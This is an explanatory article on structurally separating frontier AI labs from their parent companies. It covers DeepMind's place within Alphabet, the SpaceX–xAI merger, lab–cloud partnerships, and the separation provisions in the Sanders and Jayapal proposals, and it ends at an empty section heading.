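# Structural separation of frontier AI units inside large technology companies

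## What does it mean to separate an AI unit from its parent company?

Structural separation is a rule that forbids one business from running two particular activities. It changes how companies are organized, whereas a conduct rule leaves the company whole and limits what it may do, for instance by banning it from favouring its own products. Governments have imposed separations on banks, telephone networks and energy grids. The idea now comes up in artificial intelligence because several of the most capable AI models are built by units inside companies that also run search engines, social networks, shops, cloud services or rockets.

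A frontier AI unit is the part of a company that trains its most capable general-purpose models, and the parent is the company that owns and controls the unit. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, is an integrated developer, meaning a unit whose parent has other large businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone developers because frontier AI is their main business. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use a training-compute threshold instead. Legal duties begin when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model exceeds the threshold. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI has one at 10^26.

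### A lab inside a search company

Google bought DeepMind, then an independent London laboratory, in 2014 and changed its leadership in August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) contains the messages sent to staff about the change. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the lab and report to him, overseeing the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Demis Hassabis, who had led the lab, became its chair. Hassabis told staff they had become "the AI engine room of Google" and pointed to AI Mode and AI Overviews, two features that put Gemini's answers into Google's search pages. Kavukcuoglu also remains Google's chief AI architect, a post created to embed Gemini across the company's products, so he both runs the lab that supplies the models and oversees how Google, its main customer,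 uses them.

The reporting behind the announcement shows that the boundary between DeepMind and the rest of Google is loose. Cai (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that several nontechnical teams were moving out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure. DeepMind and the cloud division had been at odds over Google's limited supply of its own AI chips. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who no longer holds an executive title, had used his standing to push resources toward particular research areas, including recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help.

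Separating DeepMind from the rest of Google would limit some of the parent company's influence. Brin would need a seat on the lab's board, or voting shares in it, to steer its research. The lab and the cloud division would settle their dispute over chips by contract instead of appealing to a common boss. Competitive pressure would remain. According to Cai, Google delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months because internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding, and Brin urged the lab to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead. Even a fully independent DeepMind would face that pressure, because it comes from competitors.

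### What crosses the boundary

Six things pass between a frontier AI unit and its parent, and any wall has to deal with each of them separately.

The lab supplies models, and the parent distributes them to people who already use its services. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai put the Gemini app at 1 billion users in October 2026, a figure that excludes people who use Gemini only through ordinary searches. A parent with a search index or a video library can also give the lab data that a standalone developer has to collect, license or do without, and records of how people use the finished product can help train later models.

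A lab inside a group like Alphabet also draws on the parent's profits and credit. Alphabet took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and by Xinhua's figures about half of it came from search and related advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that capital spending for the quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121% of operating cash flow, and that the company also sold $12.4 billion of new stock and $28.7 billion of notes. How much of the spending is for the lab is hard to tell from outside, because cloud customers use data centers too.

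Computing power deserves its own entry because a parent can supply it without charging a market price. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, part of its financial reporting, states that the group manages technical infrastructure centrally and charges its business segments for it according to usage, headcount or revenue. These internal formulas could produce higher or lower charges than arm's-length terms, the prices and conditions that two unrelated companies would agree on.

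The last two, staff and decisions, are the hardest to see. Staff who transfer take their knowledge with them. Decisions include formal ones, such as budgets and appointments, and informal ones of the kind Cai describes, where a founder with no title tells researchers what matters.

### The ladder of separation

A unit can be separated from its parent to different degrees. *Six Degrees of Separation*, a 2006 paper by the economist Martin Cave, set out a scale for telephone companies that European regulators took up. The version in draft guidance from BEREC (2010), the body of European telecoms regulators, starts at zero with separate accounts. It then moves through a separate sales division for outside customers, equal treatment of inside and outside customers, two grades of functional separation, and legal separation, and ends at six with a change of owner. A scale for AI needs only four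 levels.

| Rung | Who appoints the unit's managers | Who gets the profit | What may still cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | The parent | The parent | Everything, so long as the books record it |
| Functional separation | The parent, sometimes under an oversight board with outside members | The parent, though managers' bonuses can follow the unit's own results | Cash and major decisions; products, data and staff only as the rules allow |
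| Legal separation | The unit's own board, whose directors the parent usually picks | The parent, as shareholder | Cash within a budget the parent sets; goods and services by contract |
| Ownership separation | A board that answers to different owners | The new owners | Whatever two unrelated companies agree to trade |

Keeping separate accounts for a frontier AI unit would be a real change. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, the company books the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities" rather than assigning it to search, cloud or any other segment. Alphabet (2026) reported an operating loss of $5.9 billion under that heading for the last quarter of 2025, up from $2.8 billion a year earlier. The heading also covers things other than models, and it consists mostly of costs. The money that Gemini helps to earn is recorded in the segments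 that use it. To give the lab true accounts, Alphabet would have to put a price on what Search owes DeepMind for Gemini and on what DeepMind owes for chips.

Under functional separation, the unit stays in the same company but gets its own managers, staff, systems and incentives. For the lower grade of separation, BEREC's draft mentions separate offices, information systems and branding. The higher grade changes governance or pay, on the reasoning that managers whose bonuses depend on the whole group's results will keep serving the group.

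Legal separation makes the unit a separate company that the parent still owns. *Three forms of BT Separation* (Cadman, 2016) shows how this differs from functional separation, the next weaker form, by comparing rival plans for Openreach, the network arm of the British telephone company BT. Under the functional separation then in force, BT employed Openreach's staff and owned the wires. Openreach's chief executive could approve investments of up to £75 million within a yearly plan that BT's board had accepted. The regulator, Ofcom, wanted a subsidiary with its own employees and, preferably, its own assets. The subsidiary's board would choose the chief executive without BT's involvement, and the chief executive would report only to that board. BT would still appoint the directors, after consulting Ofcom, and set a "financial envelope" with targets for revenue, spending, profit and cash flow.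 BT's counter-offer kept Openreach as a division but gave it a board much like the one Ofcom wanted. Cadman concluded that the two plans were closer than they looked, which suggests that the formal type of separation may matter less than who controls the budget.

Ring-fencing, which some countries chose for banks, is a stricter kind of legal separation. The unit stays in the group, but the law limits what money, risk and services may pass between it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner).

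At the top of the ladder, the parent sells the unit or spins it off. A sale brings in new owners. A spin-off normally gives its shares to the parent's existing shareholders, so a founder with a large block of votes in the parent could end up with a large block in both companies. The highest rung of Ofcom's version of the ladder, as reproduced in Cullen International's *Models of separation, equivalence of treatment* (2019), prevents this by requiring that the two companies have no significant common ownership. It also bars each from re-entering the other's market.

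Only this last rung, a change of ownership, removes the owner's incentive to shut out rivals. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries* (2001, since revised) distinguishes policies that remove this incentive from policies that only limit a company's ability to act on it. It warns that separate accounts or functional separation may leave the incentive in place. Cadman makes the same point about all the lower rungs, but adds that they make dealings between the two sides visible, and a company that expects to be caught and punished has less reason to cheat.

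The term "structural separation" has several meanings. BEREC uses it only for a full split of ownership. Jamison (2013), writing about American telephone regulation, uses it for a separate subsidiary under the same owner, which would count as legal separation on Cave's ladder. In its broad sense, the term covers both, as well as functional separation required by law. When a politician calls for "structural separation" of an AI company, readers therefore still have to find out which form the politician means.

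### Fair competition and safety are different aims

Nearly all of these forms of separation were developed to protect competitors. BT sold broadband to households and also owned the wires that rival broadband firms such as Sky and TalkTalk had to rent. Such a company can gain by serving its rivals slowly or badly. Cadman notes that the temptation grows when a regulator holds the rental price down to cost, because the company can then raise its profit only by winning more households. The OECD recommends that governments weigh the effects of separation on competition, investment, and the quality and cost of regulation, as well as the transition costs and the benefits of keeping the company whole, but it does not list dangerous products as a consideration.

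The telephone pattern only partly fits AI, even where the aim is competition. In telephones, the separated unit is the bottleneck that rivals cannot do without. A rival search engine that cannot get Gemini can buy a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but other AI developers cannot easily replace Google's search page and existing users. Separating DeepMind to protect competition would therefore mainly protect other labs from a parent that favours its own.

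The safety aim concerns whether a developer trains or releases a model that could do serious harm, and whether anyone can stop it. Suppose a law moved DeepMind into a separate subsidiary and required it to sell Gemini to every search company on the terms Google gets. Rival search engines would gain. But if the next Gemini could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, the law would not stop its release, and more companies would be offering the model to the public. Suppose instead that a law left DeepMind where it is but gave it an independent board with the power to delay a release until outside testers had finished. That might prevent the harm, but it would not help a rival lab get its chatbot in front of Google's users.

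One precedent for separation aims to protect judgement rather than rivals. Britain's competition authority proposed that the four largest accounting firms split their audit work from their consulting, with separate governance, accounts and pay, and no sharing of profits. It wanted to keep auditors' incentives from "being affected by the much greater revenue and profits" of the consulting business, in words quoted by CPIA, a British organisation concerned with audit. A large, lucrative business can distort the judgement of a smaller one that ought to be careful, which is close to the worry about an AI lab inside a search company. But the British proposal would separate the people who do the checking, while separating DeepMind from Alphabet would leave the researchers who test Gemini for dangerous abilities in the same organisation as the managers who want to release it.

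### Two hypotheses

Two competing claims about separating AI units are plausible enough to need testing. The first is that separation helps safety oversight, meaning the regulators, boards, auditors and outside testers who monitor dangerous AI development and can restrain it. A lab that is its own company has directors with legal duties, accounts that an inspector can read, and contracts with its parent instead of informal conversations. Its managers might also find it easier to refuse when the parent wants a model in its products by the end of the quarter.

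Separation also creates an opportunity for regulatory arbitrage, which means changing a company's legal form to get lighter rules while the underlying activity stays the same. For example, a law might apply only to companies that train a model above a compute threshold and earn more than a certain revenue. A parent could move the training to a new subsidiary that earns almost nothing, and the same people would go on training the same model on the same chips. Whether this avoids the law depends on whether the law counts the revenue of affiliates.

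Both claims could be true, but different evidence supports each. The first is stronger if overseers of separated businesses in other industries learned more, or stopped more, than they could before the split. The second is stronger if companies in those industries moved people, assets or risk to whichever side had lighter rules.

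## How closely are frontier AI units tied to their parents today?

At large American technology companies, the head of the frontier AI unit usually reports directly to the parent company's chief executive. Most recent reorganizations have brought these units closer to the rest of the business.

| Parent | Frontier AI unit, and whom its head answers to | Computing power and money | Where its models appear |
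|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind; since August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, to Sundar Pichai | Google's own chips and data centers; group profits, borrowing and share sales | Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs, set up in 2025 under Alexandr Wang, to Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's data centers and rented capacity; advertising profits | The Meta AI assistant, in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
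| Microsoft | A superintelligence team, set up in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, to Satya Nadella | Microsoft's Azure cloud; group profits | Copilot, alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amazon | A models-and-chips group, set up in December 2025 under Peter DeSantis, to Andy Jassy | Amazon's cloud and its own Trainium chips; group profits | The Alexa+ assistant and the Nova models sold to cloud customers |
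| SpaceX | The former xAI; Elon Musk ran it before the merger and runs SpaceX | Its own data centers; the parent's cash and investors | The Grok chatbot, also on the social network X |
| Alibaba | The Qwen team, which grew up in the cloud division; Eddie Wu took over both the division and the group in 2023 | Alibaba's cloud; group profits | The Qwen app, shopping services, cloud customers |

Microsoft sold another lab's frontier models long before it set out to build its own. *Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, describes Copilot as an assistant that Microsoft offers across its applications, and OpenAI supplied the models behind it. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, announced a new Microsoft team to build frontier models nine days after a revised agreement with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual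 tasks) on its own. Separating Suleyman's team from Microsoft would therefore not affect the company's main supply of models, which comes from OpenAI.

At Amazon, it is hard to decide where to separate the lab from the cloud business. Jassy put the builders of the Nova models in DeSantis's group with the company's chip designers and quantum computing researchers, so a separation would split that group. Meta's case is simpler because advertising brings in nearly all its revenue and its models go mostly into its own apps. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Wang, to lead the lab.

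Alibaba nearly separated its AI business voluntarily. In 2023 it planned to spin off its cloud division, which developed the Qwen models, but dropped the plan that November, citing US limits on exports of advanced chips. It has since tied Qwen to its shopping business, connecting the Qwen app in January 2026 to the Taobao marketplace and the payment service Alipay so that people could order and pay within a chat.

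Decisions to release a model are harder to trace than reporting lines. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have each published a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the steps it will take if a model has them. All five leave the decision with people inside the corporate group. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, requires one of Google's own corporate governance bodies to approve the wide release of a model with such an ability. At Alphabet, the executive in charge of building Gemini also runs the Gemini app, so developers who wanted to delay a release and product managers who wanted to go ahead would take their dispute to the same person. In China, the state has a formal role. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative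 AI service that could sway public opinion.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX announced on February 2, 2026 that it had bought xAI (O'Brien 2026, Associated Press). xAI had already absorbed X, so one company now held rockets, satellite internet, a social network and a frontier lab. According to *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Nevada filings show that the deal closed the same day. They also list SpaceX as the managing member of X.AI Holdings, which means it is an owner that runs the limited liability company directly. The lab's holding company therefore remained a separate legal entity, but SpaceX ran it.

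Money was one reason for the deal. xAI was burning $1 billion a month, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Semafor, and one of its investors told the newspaper that Musk "couldn't leave xAI alone." SpaceX, which has since gone public, spends heavily on AI. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that the segment, now named Super Intelligence, took in more than nine times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but its capital spending was more than double its revenue for the quarter.

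SpaceX does not quite fit the usual picture of an AI lab inside a much larger business. Rogers (2026), in *SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*, reports that AI brings in more revenue than rockets and satellites combined. But much of the segment is not a lab. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes its growth to Grok, leases of computing power, the purchase of the coding-tool company Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX gives investors separate accounts for AI, which Alphabet does not, but the segment total doesn't show how much Grok costs to train or how much of that cost the leasing business covers.

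The boundary may move again, since Rogers also mentions talk of a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 8.2 billion Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, and 5.3 billion Class B shares. A spin-off that copied this two-class structure could leave the same people in control of both companies.

### What happened to DeepMind's autonomy

DeepMind's founders tried for years to negotiate some independence from their owner. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, for a reported $400 million to $650 million, it promised to set up an ethics board. The promise was apparently contractual. 9to5Google, relaying a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that the two companies signed the year before the purchase. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual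 property, and it gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. The account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. The board's membership never became public, though all three founders were rumored to be on it.

If that account is right, the founders had obtained an unusual arrangement in which Google owned the company and paid its bills, while a separate body held the rights to a product that did not exist yet. A parent gives up little when it signs such rights away. They become valuable only if the lab succeeds, which is also when the parent has the most reason to contest them.

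The founders then went further and proposed giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a May 2021 Verge article that summarizes Parmy Olson's reporting in the Wall Street Journal. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had invested. DeepMind's losses had reached £477 million in 2019. In April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over.

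Oversight of DeepMind's future work went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior Google executives. Olson's report did not mention what happened to the original ethics board. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored various structures within Alphabet and still had "operational autonomy."

That phrase described day-to-day research and was probably accurate in 2021, but it became harder to apply after ChatGPT. In April 2023, Pichai merged DeepMind with Brain, Google's internal AI research team, and put Hassabis in charge of both (Fortune, 2023). Pichai said the aim was to combine the talent in one team "backed by the computational resources of Google." Alphabet also began reporting DeepMind's costs as corporate costs instead of under "Other Bets," its group of ventures outside Google. Google's *The AI opportunity* announced in October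 2024 that the product team running the Gemini app would join DeepMind too.

Hassabis gained researchers, chips and an app with a huge audience, and DeepMind went from a costly side operation to the supplier of Google's most important technology. But DeepMind gave up the possibility of staying separate from Google, because a lab that runs its parent's flagship app cannot easily be neutral about when the next model ships.

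By 2026 some DeepMind engineers thought the unit was losing its remaining separation from Google. Three of them spoke anonymously to Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, after the August reshuffle left DeepMind with a senior vice president instead of its own chief executive. They saw the change as absorbing DeepMind into the rest of the company and shifting power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

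Two episodes in Nolan's article show Google's interests affecting DeepMind. One engineer traced Gemini's weakness in coding to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. This is one person's explanation, and a standalone lab could have made the same mistake, but only a search company has search traffic to protect. The other episode is Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which lets the military run Gemini on its classified systems for any government purpose that is legal. Over 580 people at Google, some of them senior researchers in DeepMind, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned over it, and a group of London staff started a union drive. The staff who built the model had no vote on the contract. Independence might not have changed the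 outcome. Among standalone developers, OpenAI signed a similar agreement, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

### The responsibility team

The clearest dispute about independence concerns a team of about 90 people who assessed the risks of Google's models. In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the team from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September.

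Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarizes the Journal's account, which drew on an internal email and message-board discussions. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work and no longer knowing which questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company denied that the move would affect its safety programs. It said that many teams across Google work on safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of models and products.

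Google had given a different reason for moving people in the opposite direction. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsibility teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Both reasons can be sincere, since testers who sit beside the developers hear about problems early, and testers who sit together can share methods and cover more products. But Google cannot get the full benefit of both arrangements. The staff who objected in 2026 were defending the reason Google gave in 2024.

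A risk team outside DeepMind could be more independent than one inside it, for the same reason that Britain planned to split auditors from consultants. Placing the team in global affairs weakens that case, because the division exists to advance the company's position with governments, and a finding that a model could help someone make a weapon is awkward for it. Google has housed a review team there before. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an article from early 2024, the Responsible Innovation team checked projects against Google's AI principles from inside the division's compliance office, until the team lost its leader and Google restructured it. A spokesperson said then that the work would continue in a stronger form.

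The 2026 move shows that such a team has little protection in an undivided company, since Google could relocate all 90 people without asking an outside director or a regulator. Nothing here shows that the move has allowed a dangerous model to be released.

### Labs tied by contract

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent, but both depend on companies that compete with them. Training a frontier model takes more computing power than a young company can usually build for itself. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold nearly 75% of the market for rented computing infrastructure. All three have used that position to buy stakes in the labs.

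In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered the five companies involved to hand over information about these deals. Its staff reported a year later, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, that the cloud companies had acquired large equity stakes and rights to a share of the labs' revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to exercise control, or to be the exclusive supplier. The labs had promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Depending on the deal, a cloud partner could also get access to a lab's models, technical details of their performance, and confidential business figures.

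Companies that do not own each other therefore exchange nearly everything that DeepMind and Google do. In a report, the FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could make it costly for a lab to change suppliers, and could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report.

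Microsoft's tie to OpenAI is the closest of the three. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit corporation and could use its models and products until 2032. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. A minority investor can also have a lot of influence without a board seat. Microsoft had none in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

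Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of the most capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this and then confirmed it. A review board shared by two separate companies had failed to stop the one with a product to launch from going ahead without approval.

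Anthropic depends on a wider set of companies. Amazon had invested $8 billion by November 2024 and became Anthropic's main cloud and training partner, and Anthropic uses its Trainium chips. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings that became public in March 2025, but had no votes, board seat or right to send a board observer. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, the kind that DeepMind and Google's cloud division were quarrelling over in 2026. A month later Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Azure. Having several suppliers means Anthropic can refuse one of them, as DeepMind cannot do with Google, though all three suppliers also sell their own AI models.

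Britain's competition authority has considered whether such ties amount to ownership under merger law. In 2024 it found that Google's stake in Anthropic did not give Google material influence over the company. In 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so there was no merger to investigate. On this reading, a separation law that applied only to a company and the units it controls would cover DeepMind but not OpenAI.

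Alphabet has since arranged the same kind of tie with some of its own former researchers. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Pichai told staff that Alphabet would be a founding investor and its cloud partner, so the company will rent computers from Google. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean said leaving appealed to him because the new company could make decisions that were not strictly in its financial interest.

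## Who proposes separation, and where would they draw the line?

Two members of Congress have published plans that would take Google DeepMind out of Alphabet. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would separate AI from every large company's other businesses. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Seattle, released a framework in October that would also split the AI business itself, so that no company could own both the data centers and the models. Neither plan is close to becoming law, but both are specific enough to work out how they would apply to real companies.

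### From railroads to AI models

The legal scholar Lina Khan revived structural separation as a remedy for technology companies in "The Separation of Platforms and Commerce," a 2019 article in the Columbia Law Review. Her main concern was companies such as Amazon, which competes with the merchants who depend on its marketplace. Khan showed that American law used to forbid such combinations fairly often. In 1906, for example, Congress stopped railroads from hauling most goods they had produced themselves, because a railroad that owned coal mines could deny rival mines the cars they needed. She preferred separation to conduct rules partly because it is easier to enforce. A regulator can easily check what a company owns, but has to prove favouritism with information the company controls.

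Khan also worked for the House antitrust subcommittee whose staff in 2020 recommended separating the dominant platforms. Jayapal took up the idea the next year in the Ending Platform Monopolies Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes that bill as an attempt to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill, but it never became law.

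Two law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, applied the argument to AI in "An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence," which they first circulated in 2023. They described AI as a supply chain with four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and some of them also compete higher up. A cloud company with its own model has a reason to charge rival labs more or give them worse service. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore proposed rules that would keep a company in one layer from running a business in another, along with other tools borrowed from the regulation of networks and utilities.

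Two advocacy organisations reached similar conclusions that year. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, listed separating computing infrastructure from AI development among the policy options in its report *Computational Power and AI*. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, wanted governments to regulate cloud computing as a utility and separate it from the largest technology companies' other businesses.

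All these proposals would draw the line between layers of the AI supply chain rather than around AI as a whole, and Jayapal's framework does the same. Sanders would draw it around the whole supply chain, and his reason has little to do with favouritism.

### The five conditions in the Sanders bill

Sanders's plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate bill S. 4825). Most of its 38 pages set up a tax that would transfer half of every large AI company to the public. Section 4, little more than a page long, requires those companies to separate and defines separation by five conditions.

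The first condition is that an AI company may not run any business outside AI. This alone would end Alphabet in its present form.

The second condition bars an AI company from owning shares in a business outside AI, lending to it or financing it in any other way. The limits on money coming in are looser, and nothing in section 4 stops a search company from lending billions of dollars to the lab it used to own.

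The third condition bars any entity that engages in another business from holding the AI company, so a company could not get around the first condition by putting its AI business into a subsidiary. The bill therefore requires ownership separation, the top rung of the ladder. But it doesn't specify what percentage stake counts as "held." On a strict reading, Microsoft would have to sell its minority stake in OpenAI, and even an investment fund with a few shares might have to sell them. A looser reading would affect only a controlling parent. On either reading, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could apparently own large blocks of shares in both halves of a divided Alphabet, because they are individuals and the condition applies only to entities with other businesses. Ofcom's version of the ladder forbids that kind of common ownership.

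Under the fourth condition, an AI company may not share an officer or director with any entity that is not an AI company. Sundar Pichai would have to choose between Google's search business and its AI. The condition is meant to keep other businesses out of AI, but it has no exception for charities, so it could also weaken nonprofit oversight of OpenAI. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation kept control of the new for-profit corporation, and most of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. Unless the foundation counted as an AI company, those directors would have to give up one of the two seats.

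The last condition bans joint ventures with entities that are not AI companies. A lab could sell its model to a hospital chain, but the two could not set up a company together. None of the five conditions limits ordinary contracts, so Google's search business could keep using Gemini, even under an exclusive deal.

Several of these limits apply only to dealings with parties outside AI. Section 4 would not stop two competing labs from sharing a director or forming a joint venture together, although existing antitrust law restricts both.

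### Who would have to separate?

The bill covers a company if its AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year, counting companies under common control together. Receipts from other businesses do not count, so the bill would not cover a large bank that merely uses AI.

The definition of an AI business covers any business "engaged in activities related to" AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. AI services means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, the same threshold as in the European Union's AI Act. The Treasury would adjust the threshold each year as training methods improve. AI computing infrastructure means chips, and products containing them, that will go into AI data centers or help train or run models at scale.

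A data center qualifies if it develops or runs AI models at scale. It also qualifies, whatever its computers are used for, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

These definitions cover far more than the frontier labs. Nvidia would count as an AI company and would have to give up businesses unrelated to AI. Robotics includes machines that use AI to work even partly independently of human control, so a manufacturer that sold more than $200 million of self-driving tractors a year would have to separate them from its ordinary tractors. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, makes the milder claim that the tax would probably affect more than the industry's leading firms.

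The bill's $200 million test makes sense for choosing which companies to tax, but it is a poor guide to which ones need watching because it could miss a dangerous lab. A company might train a very capable model on rented computers and sell nothing, and so have no receipts to count. This was roughly the plan of Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, intending to release no product before superintelligence.

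Companies already over the threshold would have 90 days after the bill became law to separate, and any company that crossed it later would have 90 days from that point. eBay's voluntary spin-off of the payment company PayPal took about ten months, from the announcement in September 2014 to completion the following July. Alphabet would have less than a third of that time to divide staff, patents, debts and data centers that it has never accounted for separately. The Federal Trade Commission would have to make companies comply, but section 4 contains no penalty for missing the deadline and no way to extend it.

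### Why a tax bill breaks up companies

The separation clause is there because of the tax. A company would make a one-time payment in newly issued shares, enough to give the government 50% of its equity. In the American Action Forum's example, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. Someone with ten of the original shares would go from owning 10% of the company to 5%. The same dilution would happen within each class of shares, so a founder with 52% of the votes would be left with 26%.

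The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would separate a company's AI business from its other businesses so that the government would own half of the AI business alone. If the bill's tax were applied to Alphabet as it stands, the public would also get half of YouTube. According to a summary of the bill, the purpose of the break-up is "ensuring the public receives an ownership stake in only the AI business." Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains the clause in the same way.

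Under the bill, a company that has to separate would owe the tax when it finishes separating or when its 90 days run out, whichever comes first, so missing the deadline would not postpone the tax. The text has a gap, however, because the tax falls on the "separated entity," and a company that missed the deadline might not have one yet. A company that underpaid would owe additional shares, calculated as if the rate were 60%.

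A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares and place directors on each company's board. With half the votes, it could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it placed could put those goals ahead of profits, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

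### The Jayapal framework

Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to get permission to operate. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress, and smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. Each charter would need renewed approval every ten years. The model is the national bank charter. Banking also offers a precedent for separation, since Congress split commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929.

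A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal argues that chip and cloud companies should not control the models that depend on them. A chartered company also could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would ban overlapping boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive deals that bundle products. Companies that used a dominant position to suppress competitors or lock in users could face separation orders.

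The rules on cross-shareholdings and exclusive deals go beyond section 4 of the Sanders bill. They cover the contracts and minority stakes that tie the standalone labs to their cloud suppliers.

Each chartered company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and the board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. High-risk systems would need to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

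The framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its limits apply to particular corporate structures, but Jayapal settled one case in an interview on December 1, 2026. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports that the interviewer asked whether Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, said it would.

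### Alphabet and Amazon under both plans

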